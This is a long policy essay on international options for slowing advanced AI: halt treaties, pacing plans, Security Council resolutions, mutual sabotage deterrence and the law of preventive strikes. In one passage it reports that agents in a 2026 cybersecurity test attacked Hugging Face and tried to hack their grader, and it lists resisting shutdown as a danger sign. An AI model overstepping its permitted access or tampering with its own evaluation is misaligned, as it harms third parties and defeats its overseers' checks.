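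Scher and colleagues take their threefold annual rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A sixfold annual improvement is slightly above that range. At the rates Ho's team estimated, a hundredfold fall in computation would take about 4.4 years, with a range of 2.8 to 7.8 years.

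Newer estimates have not settled the rate of progress. In late 2025, Ho and other researchers compared models across many benchmarks and found a higher rate, though broadly consistent with earlier work. Around the same time, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested individual improvements. They found that most of the past gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. This is encouraging for supporters of a halt because they worry most about small, unmonitored training runs.

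All these estimates largely describe a period when humans did the research. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If so, a threefold annual rate could be too low for any years before a halt begins. Progress can also jump. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

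The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

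Enforcement might be possible because few people do the most important work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But millions of people know the basics, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

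A research ban would probably slow the erosion but is unlikely to end it. If the ban cut the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the hundredfold fall would still take less than 18 years. Governments would have to either lower the limits during a halt that lasted for decades or end the halt before researchers were ready.

### Milder designs

Governments could agree on danger signs in advance and halt advanced AI development only when one appeared. A sign might be an AI system that can do most AI research unaided, or one that resists shutdown. Such a treaty would require much less of governments that doubt the danger, because they would give up nothing until a sign appeared. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a related approach, defining pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified level of capability.

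Scher and colleagues reply that tests cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a company has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as further training, which is harder than controlling training alone. Governments would probably also disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded the agents. Amodei treats this as a warning to the whole industry but admits it is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

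Another option is to inspect AI development without stopping it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules on advanced AI. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. This resembles the nuclear system, in which states accept inspections partly to get civilian technology. But AI inspectors would have to judge whether a company's safety tests are good enough, which is more subjective than measuring enriched uranium.

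Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train leading models in a joint project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar partnership without the superpowers, in which mid-sized economies would combine their resources to build their own leading models. It reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The partnership might protect its members' independence, but by itself it would add a competitor to the race. A joint project reduces the danger of a race only if its members stop building rival systems and most of the leading developers join. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt to a joint project because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align such systems. They mention a globally monitored project only as a possible condition for lifting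 the halt.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed slowing development without banning it. In its scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal bans very rapid progress through automated AI research. Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each government would regulate its own companies while others checked the results. Developers would publish what they did in their research data centres, and several countries would reach similar abilities. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had added under the deal. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the monitoring hardware at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The plan leaves governments much more authority than a world regulator would, but it requires companies to reveal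 methods they now guard closely.

The proposal with the most support inside the industry is also the vaguest. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

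Amodei went further that September. He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

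The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. The evaluators could still be useful. They would see how companies train their models, which inspectors counting chips would miss, and governments could later give foreign inspectors the same access.

The designs divide the four tasks of a security regime very differently:

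| Design | Set a rule | Detect breaches | Stop a state that refuses | Limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Clear numbers for training and chips, vaguer limits on research | Inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Chip embargo and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Little, beyond switching off monitored chips |
| Danger-sign treaty | As clear as the agreed signs | Needs testing inside companies | Needs a separate agreement | Little, since the system may already exist |
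| Inspection agency | Common standards for national laws | Its main task | Loss of access to chips | None |
| Joint project | Binds its own members | Members see one another's work | None | None |
| *AI 2040* plan | Speed limit on automated research | Published research and mutual checks | Each side can destroy the other's new chips | Little |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Limits still to be written | Outside evaluators in companies | National law for companies, export controls on China | None |

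The employees' letter performs none of these tasks yet, since it asks only for the tools.

### Lost benefits and disputed risks

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he counts such deaths among the harms of delay. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice some benefits, but argue that people could keep using today's systems and that specialised medical AI could still improve. These would make up for only part of the loss if the best treatments would come from more capable general systems.

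The length of delay worth accepting depends on the size of the risk. Around 60 million people die each year. Suppose the banned systems would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. If a halt removed a 10% risk of advanced AI killing all 8 billion people alive, it would save 800 million lives on average, enough to justify about 130 years of delay. At a 3% risk the figure falls to 40 years, and at 0.38% to five. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour a longer halt. It also assumes the halt works perfectly, which overstates the benefit.

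The two smaller numbers come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of their view, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. All these numbers rest on judgment, unlike an engineer's estimate for a nuclear reactor, which can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail.

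Some researchers reject the premises of this view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that led to modern AI, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he dismisses fears that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, and that people can control it by familiar means such as audits and limits on access. They favor making society more resilient, and warn that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted organizations would concentrate power.

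Events in 2026 have weakened the doubts about timing. According to the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, the employees' letter is based on a claim that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research. Those employees can see unreleased systems, although people who join AI companies may expect more from AI than others do. Someone could accept their forecast and still share LeCun's view of extinction, because faster progress does not show that superintelligence would kill everyone.

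Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to set a low limit, because governments could raise it later but could not undo extinction. This is a good argument for preparing a halt, but it is weaker as a reason to impose one now, since the smallest of the three risk estimates would justify years of delay but not decades.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

The agreement would give governments a list of AI researchers, records of where they work and a reason to question them. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could use such powers against critics. It could also call a dissident's research dangerous, and people outside the field would struggle to check the claim.

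Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think that staying on the current course is worse. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, possibly with a government's help. If people could control it, one to ten of them might hold unmatched economic and military power. The draft also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum abroad.

This answer is strongest for people who already believe superintelligence is near. Others would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit. Control of the system is also a concern, because a Council of two governments, including one that its citizens cannot vote out, would decide which AI research the rest of the world may do. Independent courts and published decisions would help, but the draft has much more detail on protecting secrets than on how researchers could appeal a ban they think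 is mistaken.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Since then, the heads of several leading companies have asked for a slower pace, but governments have not followed. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason to be suspicious, because The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would combine pacing with limits on the chips China can buy.

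AI companies say competition keeps them from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which each developer may want to slow down but none can risk doing so alone. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that the problem is so hard for people as powerful as the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and asks whether they could arrange a mutual pause if they met and decided on one. These leaders could probably do more than they have, but competition law may limit private deals between them, and they do not control Chinese developers.

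Governments can also move quickly when they want to. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that American officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. *The scramble*, an essay on how a pacing deal might come about, predicts that the process will start with an emergency meeting with the president, with no time to build an expert bureaucracy first. This is a reason to write drafts like Scher's before anyone is ready to sign them.

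Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Washington would probably reject a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved America's advantage as containment. A halt at a fixed limit avoids part of this dispute because both sides stop at the same level, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up the larger lead.

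Time is also short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Neither government would have to accept a halt first, and the work would be useful both for the opening stage of Scher's agreement and for any of the milder designs.

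## The view that unwilling states should be compelled

Guidelines and verification tools do little to restrain a government that rejects them. Supporters of compulsion think that if State B continues work that could kill people everywhere, other states should make it stop, first through sanctions and then by force if sanctions fail. They disagree about who should do this. Some rely on the Security Council, which can lawfully override B's refusal. Others expect powerful states to act alone, because a veto will block the Council in many of the most important cases.

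### How the Council made a law for every state

The Council usually uses its Chapter VII powers against a particular country or armed group. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it for a broader resolution that would make every state outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The existing treaties mostly bound governments and did little about private dealers. A few months later the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, which showed how serious this gap was.

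The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which passed unanimously that April, declares that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. It puts three duties on every state:

- to give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons;
- to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use them;
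- to secure the related materials and control their export.

A non-state actor is a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority. The resolution therefore has little bearing on a weapons programme that B's own government runs. It also does not cover a private company that alters a virus to make a vaccine, however carelessly, because the company is not making a weapon.

Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that the resolution binds all UN members and came faster than a treaty would have, but does not authorise force. A committee of all fifteen Council members, helped by a small group of experts, oversees it by reading national reports and recording which laws each state has. The committee also puts governments that need help in touch with those that offer it. It cannot search a laboratory or punish anyone, and its experts visit a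 country only by invitation.

More than 180 states have sent the committee at least one report. This looks much better than the record of yearly reports under the BWC, but one report in two decades is a low bar. According to UN figures, 156 states had named a contact person by late 2025 and 39 had submitted voluntary action plans. The committee and its experts visited four states that year. At a 2026 briefing, Council members were still worried about uneven capacities and poor access to technical help, especially in developing countries (UNODA, 2026). The 1540 Committee (2025) lists comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, but such reviews mostly count the measures states have adopted and provide much less evidence of whether a customs officer would recognise a suspicious shipment.

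The main objection is that the Council acted as a world legislature. In a treaty negotiation, a state can bargain over the text and then refuse to join. By contrast, the five permanent members discussed the draft of Resolution 1540 among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes the result as a code of conduct that those five could agree on. India objected that the Council was taking over the role of treaty negotiations. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee other states' weapons laws, though it voted for the final text.

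The Council has a good answer to the legal objection, because states accepted its power to bind them when they joined the UN, and Article 39 of the Charter does not limit threats to the peace to particular countries or events. The political objection is harder to answer, and it helps explain why the resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves each government to decide what those are.

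### Whether the method could cover AI and risky biology

The Security Council could probably find a threat to the peace without waiting for an attack. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had released the virus deliberately. It could reach the same conclusion about research on pandemic viruses in badly secured laboratories, or about an attempt to build superintelligence without safeguards. It could then pass a resolution obliging every state to license the work, secure the viruses or model weights, and prosecute anyone who works without a licence.

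Biology is the easier subject, because many governments already license high-security laboratories. The 2004 resolution also covers a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, since the ban doesn't depend on the tools used. A new resolution would mainly need to extend coverage to research that is dangerous but has a peaceful purpose.

The veto would probably stop the Security Council from compelling states to accept limits on advanced AI. The United States rejects international control of the technology, and China has offered no limits on its own developers. The five permanent members agreed in 2004 partly because they were regulating people none of them wanted armed. They might agree again on keeping dangerous AI systems away from terrorists, but that would not restrict the companies building those systems. Even if the Council did regulate developers, it would need another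 vote to punish a state that ignored the rules.

In 2015 the Council found a way to avoid the second problem. Resolution 2231 endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran and suspended UN sanctions, but any party to the deal could report a serious breach. The old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto helped enforcement instead of blocking it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions in September. Russia and China, two of the countries that mattered most, called the move invalid, so the sanctions lost much of their force there. An AI resolution could copy this design, but the United States and China would have to agree in advance to a penalty that neither could veto.

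### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that major powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because a rival that kept control of the technology might be able to defeat even a nuclear-armed enemy, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

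The proposed response escalates in steps. A state first spies on the rival's project to learn how advanced it is. It then tries covert sabotage, for example by degrading a training run so that the model performs worse than its developers expect. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The three want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

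Supporters of this view expect rivals to hold back because racing would no longer benefit them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Many companies guard their secrets badly, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects to lose its project before completing it has a reason to negotiate. Sabotage could also enforce a later agreement that had no other means of enforcement, much as the *AI 2040* plan would let each side destroy the other's new chips.

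### Visibility, red lines and escalation

A government must know what its rival is doing before it can decide to interfere. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it will. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that it had trained cheaply. Progress may also come too fast to track or happen at many sites at once, and spying on a rival's research is hard to separate from stealing it. If China bought huge numbers of chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and it might also miss a real bid.

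Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their plan adds transparency to reduce them. This is fair, but a government that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects, and has prepared the means, can do more damage by acting on a mistaken report than one that hasn't.

Researchers also disagree about when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say that AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and that a developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI systems carrying out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty for a halt, has argued that such research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks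 and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. They add that a red line can work without being exact, since American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

A vague threat can deter an attack on a power grid because everybody knows that causing a blackout is hostile. But several ordinary companies openly aim to automate AI research. If employees still approve each experiment but AI systems design and run all of them, Beijing and Washington could honestly disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

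The danger of escalation is the most serious objection. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and American leaders might ignore their threats if they expected this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he first made with two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

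*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, shows why the nuclear comparison is weak. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supposes that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and causes damage *D*. With an upfront cost of *I*, the attacker breaks even when

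π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of working, and at least 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of a successful strike close to zero, so each side can safely wait. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in an AGI race, because a leader that succeeds dominates the follower completely, and a leader that loses control of the system ruins both.

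MAIM is meant to replace that missing safety, but it can do so only if the follower stops the leader in time. The follower therefore has more reason to strike as the leader seems to get closer to success. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM depends on preventing a project rather than retaliating afterwards. They argue that threats can still be useful if the rival keeps going, because it must then spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

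All of this assumes that superintelligence brings sudden, total power. Mazarr expects it to arrive gradually and unevenly, and prefers formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure so that an attack could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes preventing conflict by making AI systems and their suppliers more resilient. This approach is less likely to start a war, but hiding data centres from missiles also hides them from inspectors, so both countries would find a treaty on AI harder to verify.

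### Whether a strike would be lawful

Suppose State A learns that a company in State B will start training an AI system next week. A's experts think nobody could control the system. A asks the Security Council for help, a permanent member vetoes the request, and A considers destroying the data centre.

Since B has not attacked, A cannot claim to be responding to an armed attack and would have to argue that it may act first. Lawyers who accept that argument usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the border in 1837 and set the boat on fire. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

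Anticipatory self-defence is force against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive self-defence is force against a danger that may develop later, such as a weapon another state might one day finish and use. Many governments and lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence, at least in narrow cases, but very few accept preventive self-defence. Politicians blur the two by calling both "pre-emptive". Chris Gevers, a South African law professor interviewed for the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026), said that self-defence requires an imminent attack and that dangerous capabilities are not enough. If they were, each state could decide for itself when the Charter applied.

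The United States and Britain read imminence more broadly, and also consider how severe the attack would be and whether the victim would have a later chance to stop it. This broader reading gives A its best argument, because there might be no later chance to stop superintelligence. But it still requires that somebody be planning an attack, and nobody is if A fears an accident or a loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. The Nicaragua judgment makes that hard to accept, since it leaves states free to arm unless they have agreed otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union did not commit armed attacks when they each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.

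The plea of necessity looks more promising because it doesn't require an attack. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously damage another state's essential interest or have helped cause the peril. In 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because its evidence showed only possible harm, and A's experts would face the same difficulty. A bigger obstacle is that the articles do not allow necessity to excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression. Most lawyers therefore think it cannot justify bombing another country.

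Countermeasures avoid this problem because they do not involve force. If B had broken the law by failing to supervise the company, A could freeze B's assets or suspend a trade or aviation agreement. A would normally first have to call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its measures would also have to be reversible as far as possible.

Covert cyber operations are harder to classify. Lawyers usually compare their effects with those of ordinary weapons. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. The first Tallinn Manual, an unofficial study of the law on cyber warfare, classes it as a use of force. An operation that secretly spoils a training run might not count as one, because it breaks no machines, but it could still violate B's sovereignty. A could defend the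 operation as a countermeasure, but it can hardly pressure B into changing course if B doesn't know about it.

The rungs of the MAIM ladder therefore have very different legal positions:

| What A does without Council approval | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Spies on the project | No general ban, but entering B's territory or computers may be unlawful |
| Cuts off chips, aid or trade | Lawful unless A has promised otherwise; a countermeasure may excuse a broken promise |
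| Secretly degrades a training run | Disputed; possibly lawful as a countermeasure |
| Wrecks equipment by cyberattack | Probably a use of force, so lawful only in self-defence |
| Bombs the data centre or laboratory | A use of force, so lawful only in self-defence |

Even in a lawful war, states may attack only certain targets. A company's data centre is normally a civilian object, and A could attack it only if it made an effective contribution to B's military action. The same data centre may also host services for hospitals and banks.

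### Osirak and Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel claimed self-defence, saying Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions.

Israel did remove the reactor, and many people later saw the attack as a success. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm weapons programme before the attack, and started one in secret afterwards. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Israel's destruction of a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007 is a better case for force, because Syria never rebuilt the reactor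 and few governments protested.

The United States based its formal legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, although President Bush had also defended acting before a threat was fully formed. Most international lawyers rejected that use of the resolutions. The American teams that failed to find the mobile laboratories also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. UN weapons inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the war. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed.

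Attacking a biological laboratory on secret evidence risks repeating the mistake made in Iraq. American intelligence agencies had studied the country for more than a decade before the 2003 invasion and still wrongly concluded that it had weapons of mass destruction.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire began two days later. Israel said it was stopping an imminent danger, and the United States said it was helping to defend Israel. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but didn't explain why the danger from Iran counted as imminent. China and Russia condemned the attacks, and in July the BRICS group, which also includes Brazil and India, called them a violation of international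 law. The reaction was much more divided than in 1981.

The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and destroyed buildings that inspectors used to visit, but nobody outside Iran can say exactly how long it delayed the country's nuclear program. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the war, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and months later the agency still could not verify where the uranium was. The attackers had also lost track of it, though it was the material they feared most.

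The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of negotiations in Geneva, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing at least 115 children according to the Mail & Guardian. In *Neither preemptive nor legal*, Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres (2026) argue that the attack failed the *Caroline* test. They cite reports that US intelligence thought Iran would need three years to build a weapon, and note that Israel called the strikes "preventive". In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, writes that the American letter to the Security Council failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

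Grunstein argues the opposing case in *War against Iran*. He says Iran had been fighting the United States for decades, directly and through armed groups, so the strikes were part of an existing conflict and did not need a new imminent threat. He also treats Iran's later attacks on shipping as proof of the danger. The first argument could be sound if the fighting was continuous, but applied loosely, it would let any two old enemies attack each other at any time. The second is weak because Iran's response to being bombed does not show what it would have done otherwise.

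By Grunstein's own account, Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz by early March, disrupting about a fifth of the world's oil supply. In June the United States struck southern Iran despite a ceasefire. Iran called this a violation of international law and cited its right of self-defence when it retaliated, according to Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026).

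Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear work. The comparison made sense in September 2025, when the fighting had lasted twelve days, but it is less reassuring now that a second round of fighting has become a regional war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. A closer precedent may be the American debate in 1963 and 1964 over whether to attack China's nuclear programme before its first test. Officials decided against it, and China became a nuclear power.

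### Why force suits data centres better than laboratories

A strike on a very large data centre would at least destroy chips that the owner might wait a long time to replace. If A controls part of the chip supply, it can make that wait longer. But the strike must come before the company finishes the model and copies it elsewhere.

A small pathogen laboratory is harder to find and easier to rebuild. B could replace the equipment in weeks, and the scientists' knowledge would survive unless A killed them. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a factory in Khartoum that made medicines for Sudan, a poor country, because it suspected that the factory was linked to chemical weapons. The evidence included a soil sample, and American officials later disagreed about whether the evidence had justified the attack.

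Bombing a laboratory could also cause the outbreak A wants to prevent. The blast could break open containers or free infected animals, and exposed workers might go home to their families, although fire may kill the virus. Bombing would also destroy the samples doctors need to make a test or a vaccine. A would do better to persuade B's police to enter the building, or to press B with sanctions until they do.

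## The view that a global authority is needed

A government may refuse to act against a dangerous laboratory on its territory, whatever other states do. Supporters of a global authority think that nobody's survival should depend on that government's decision. They want an institution above national governments, with the legal right to enter the laboratory and close it. Governments discussed such an institution most seriously in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under certain conditions.

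### One owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group delivered its plan in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

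The consultants rejected the simplest idea, which was to let states run their own nuclear plants and send inspectors to check them. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to find hidden misuse inside a lawful business. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would:

- own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and do all the mining;
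- build and run the plants that produce material suitable for bombs;
- study atomic explosives, so that it learned of new dangers before any government did;
- license states to run safer equipment, such as small research reactors, on fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The consultants argued that a forbidden mine would be much easier to find than hidden misuse at a permitted one.

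The plan also had to work if a government turned against the Authority. The Acheson-Lilienthal report says that international guards could offer little more than token resistance to the host country. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among many countries. A state that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lasting advantage, because its rivals would have similar plants and at least a year before it could build enough bombs to affect a war. Under the plan, the United States would lose its lead over several years.

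### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

*The Baruch Plan*, Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but made punishment central. States would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to block these penalties. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Time's *international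 faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. Each state would punish its own offenders. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have disarmed before anyone checked what Soviet scientists were doing. Baruch's order was just as one-sided, since the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs.

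The Soviet position shifted slightly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that in October 1946 a scientific adviser warned the Soviet government that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and by early 1947 it had failed.

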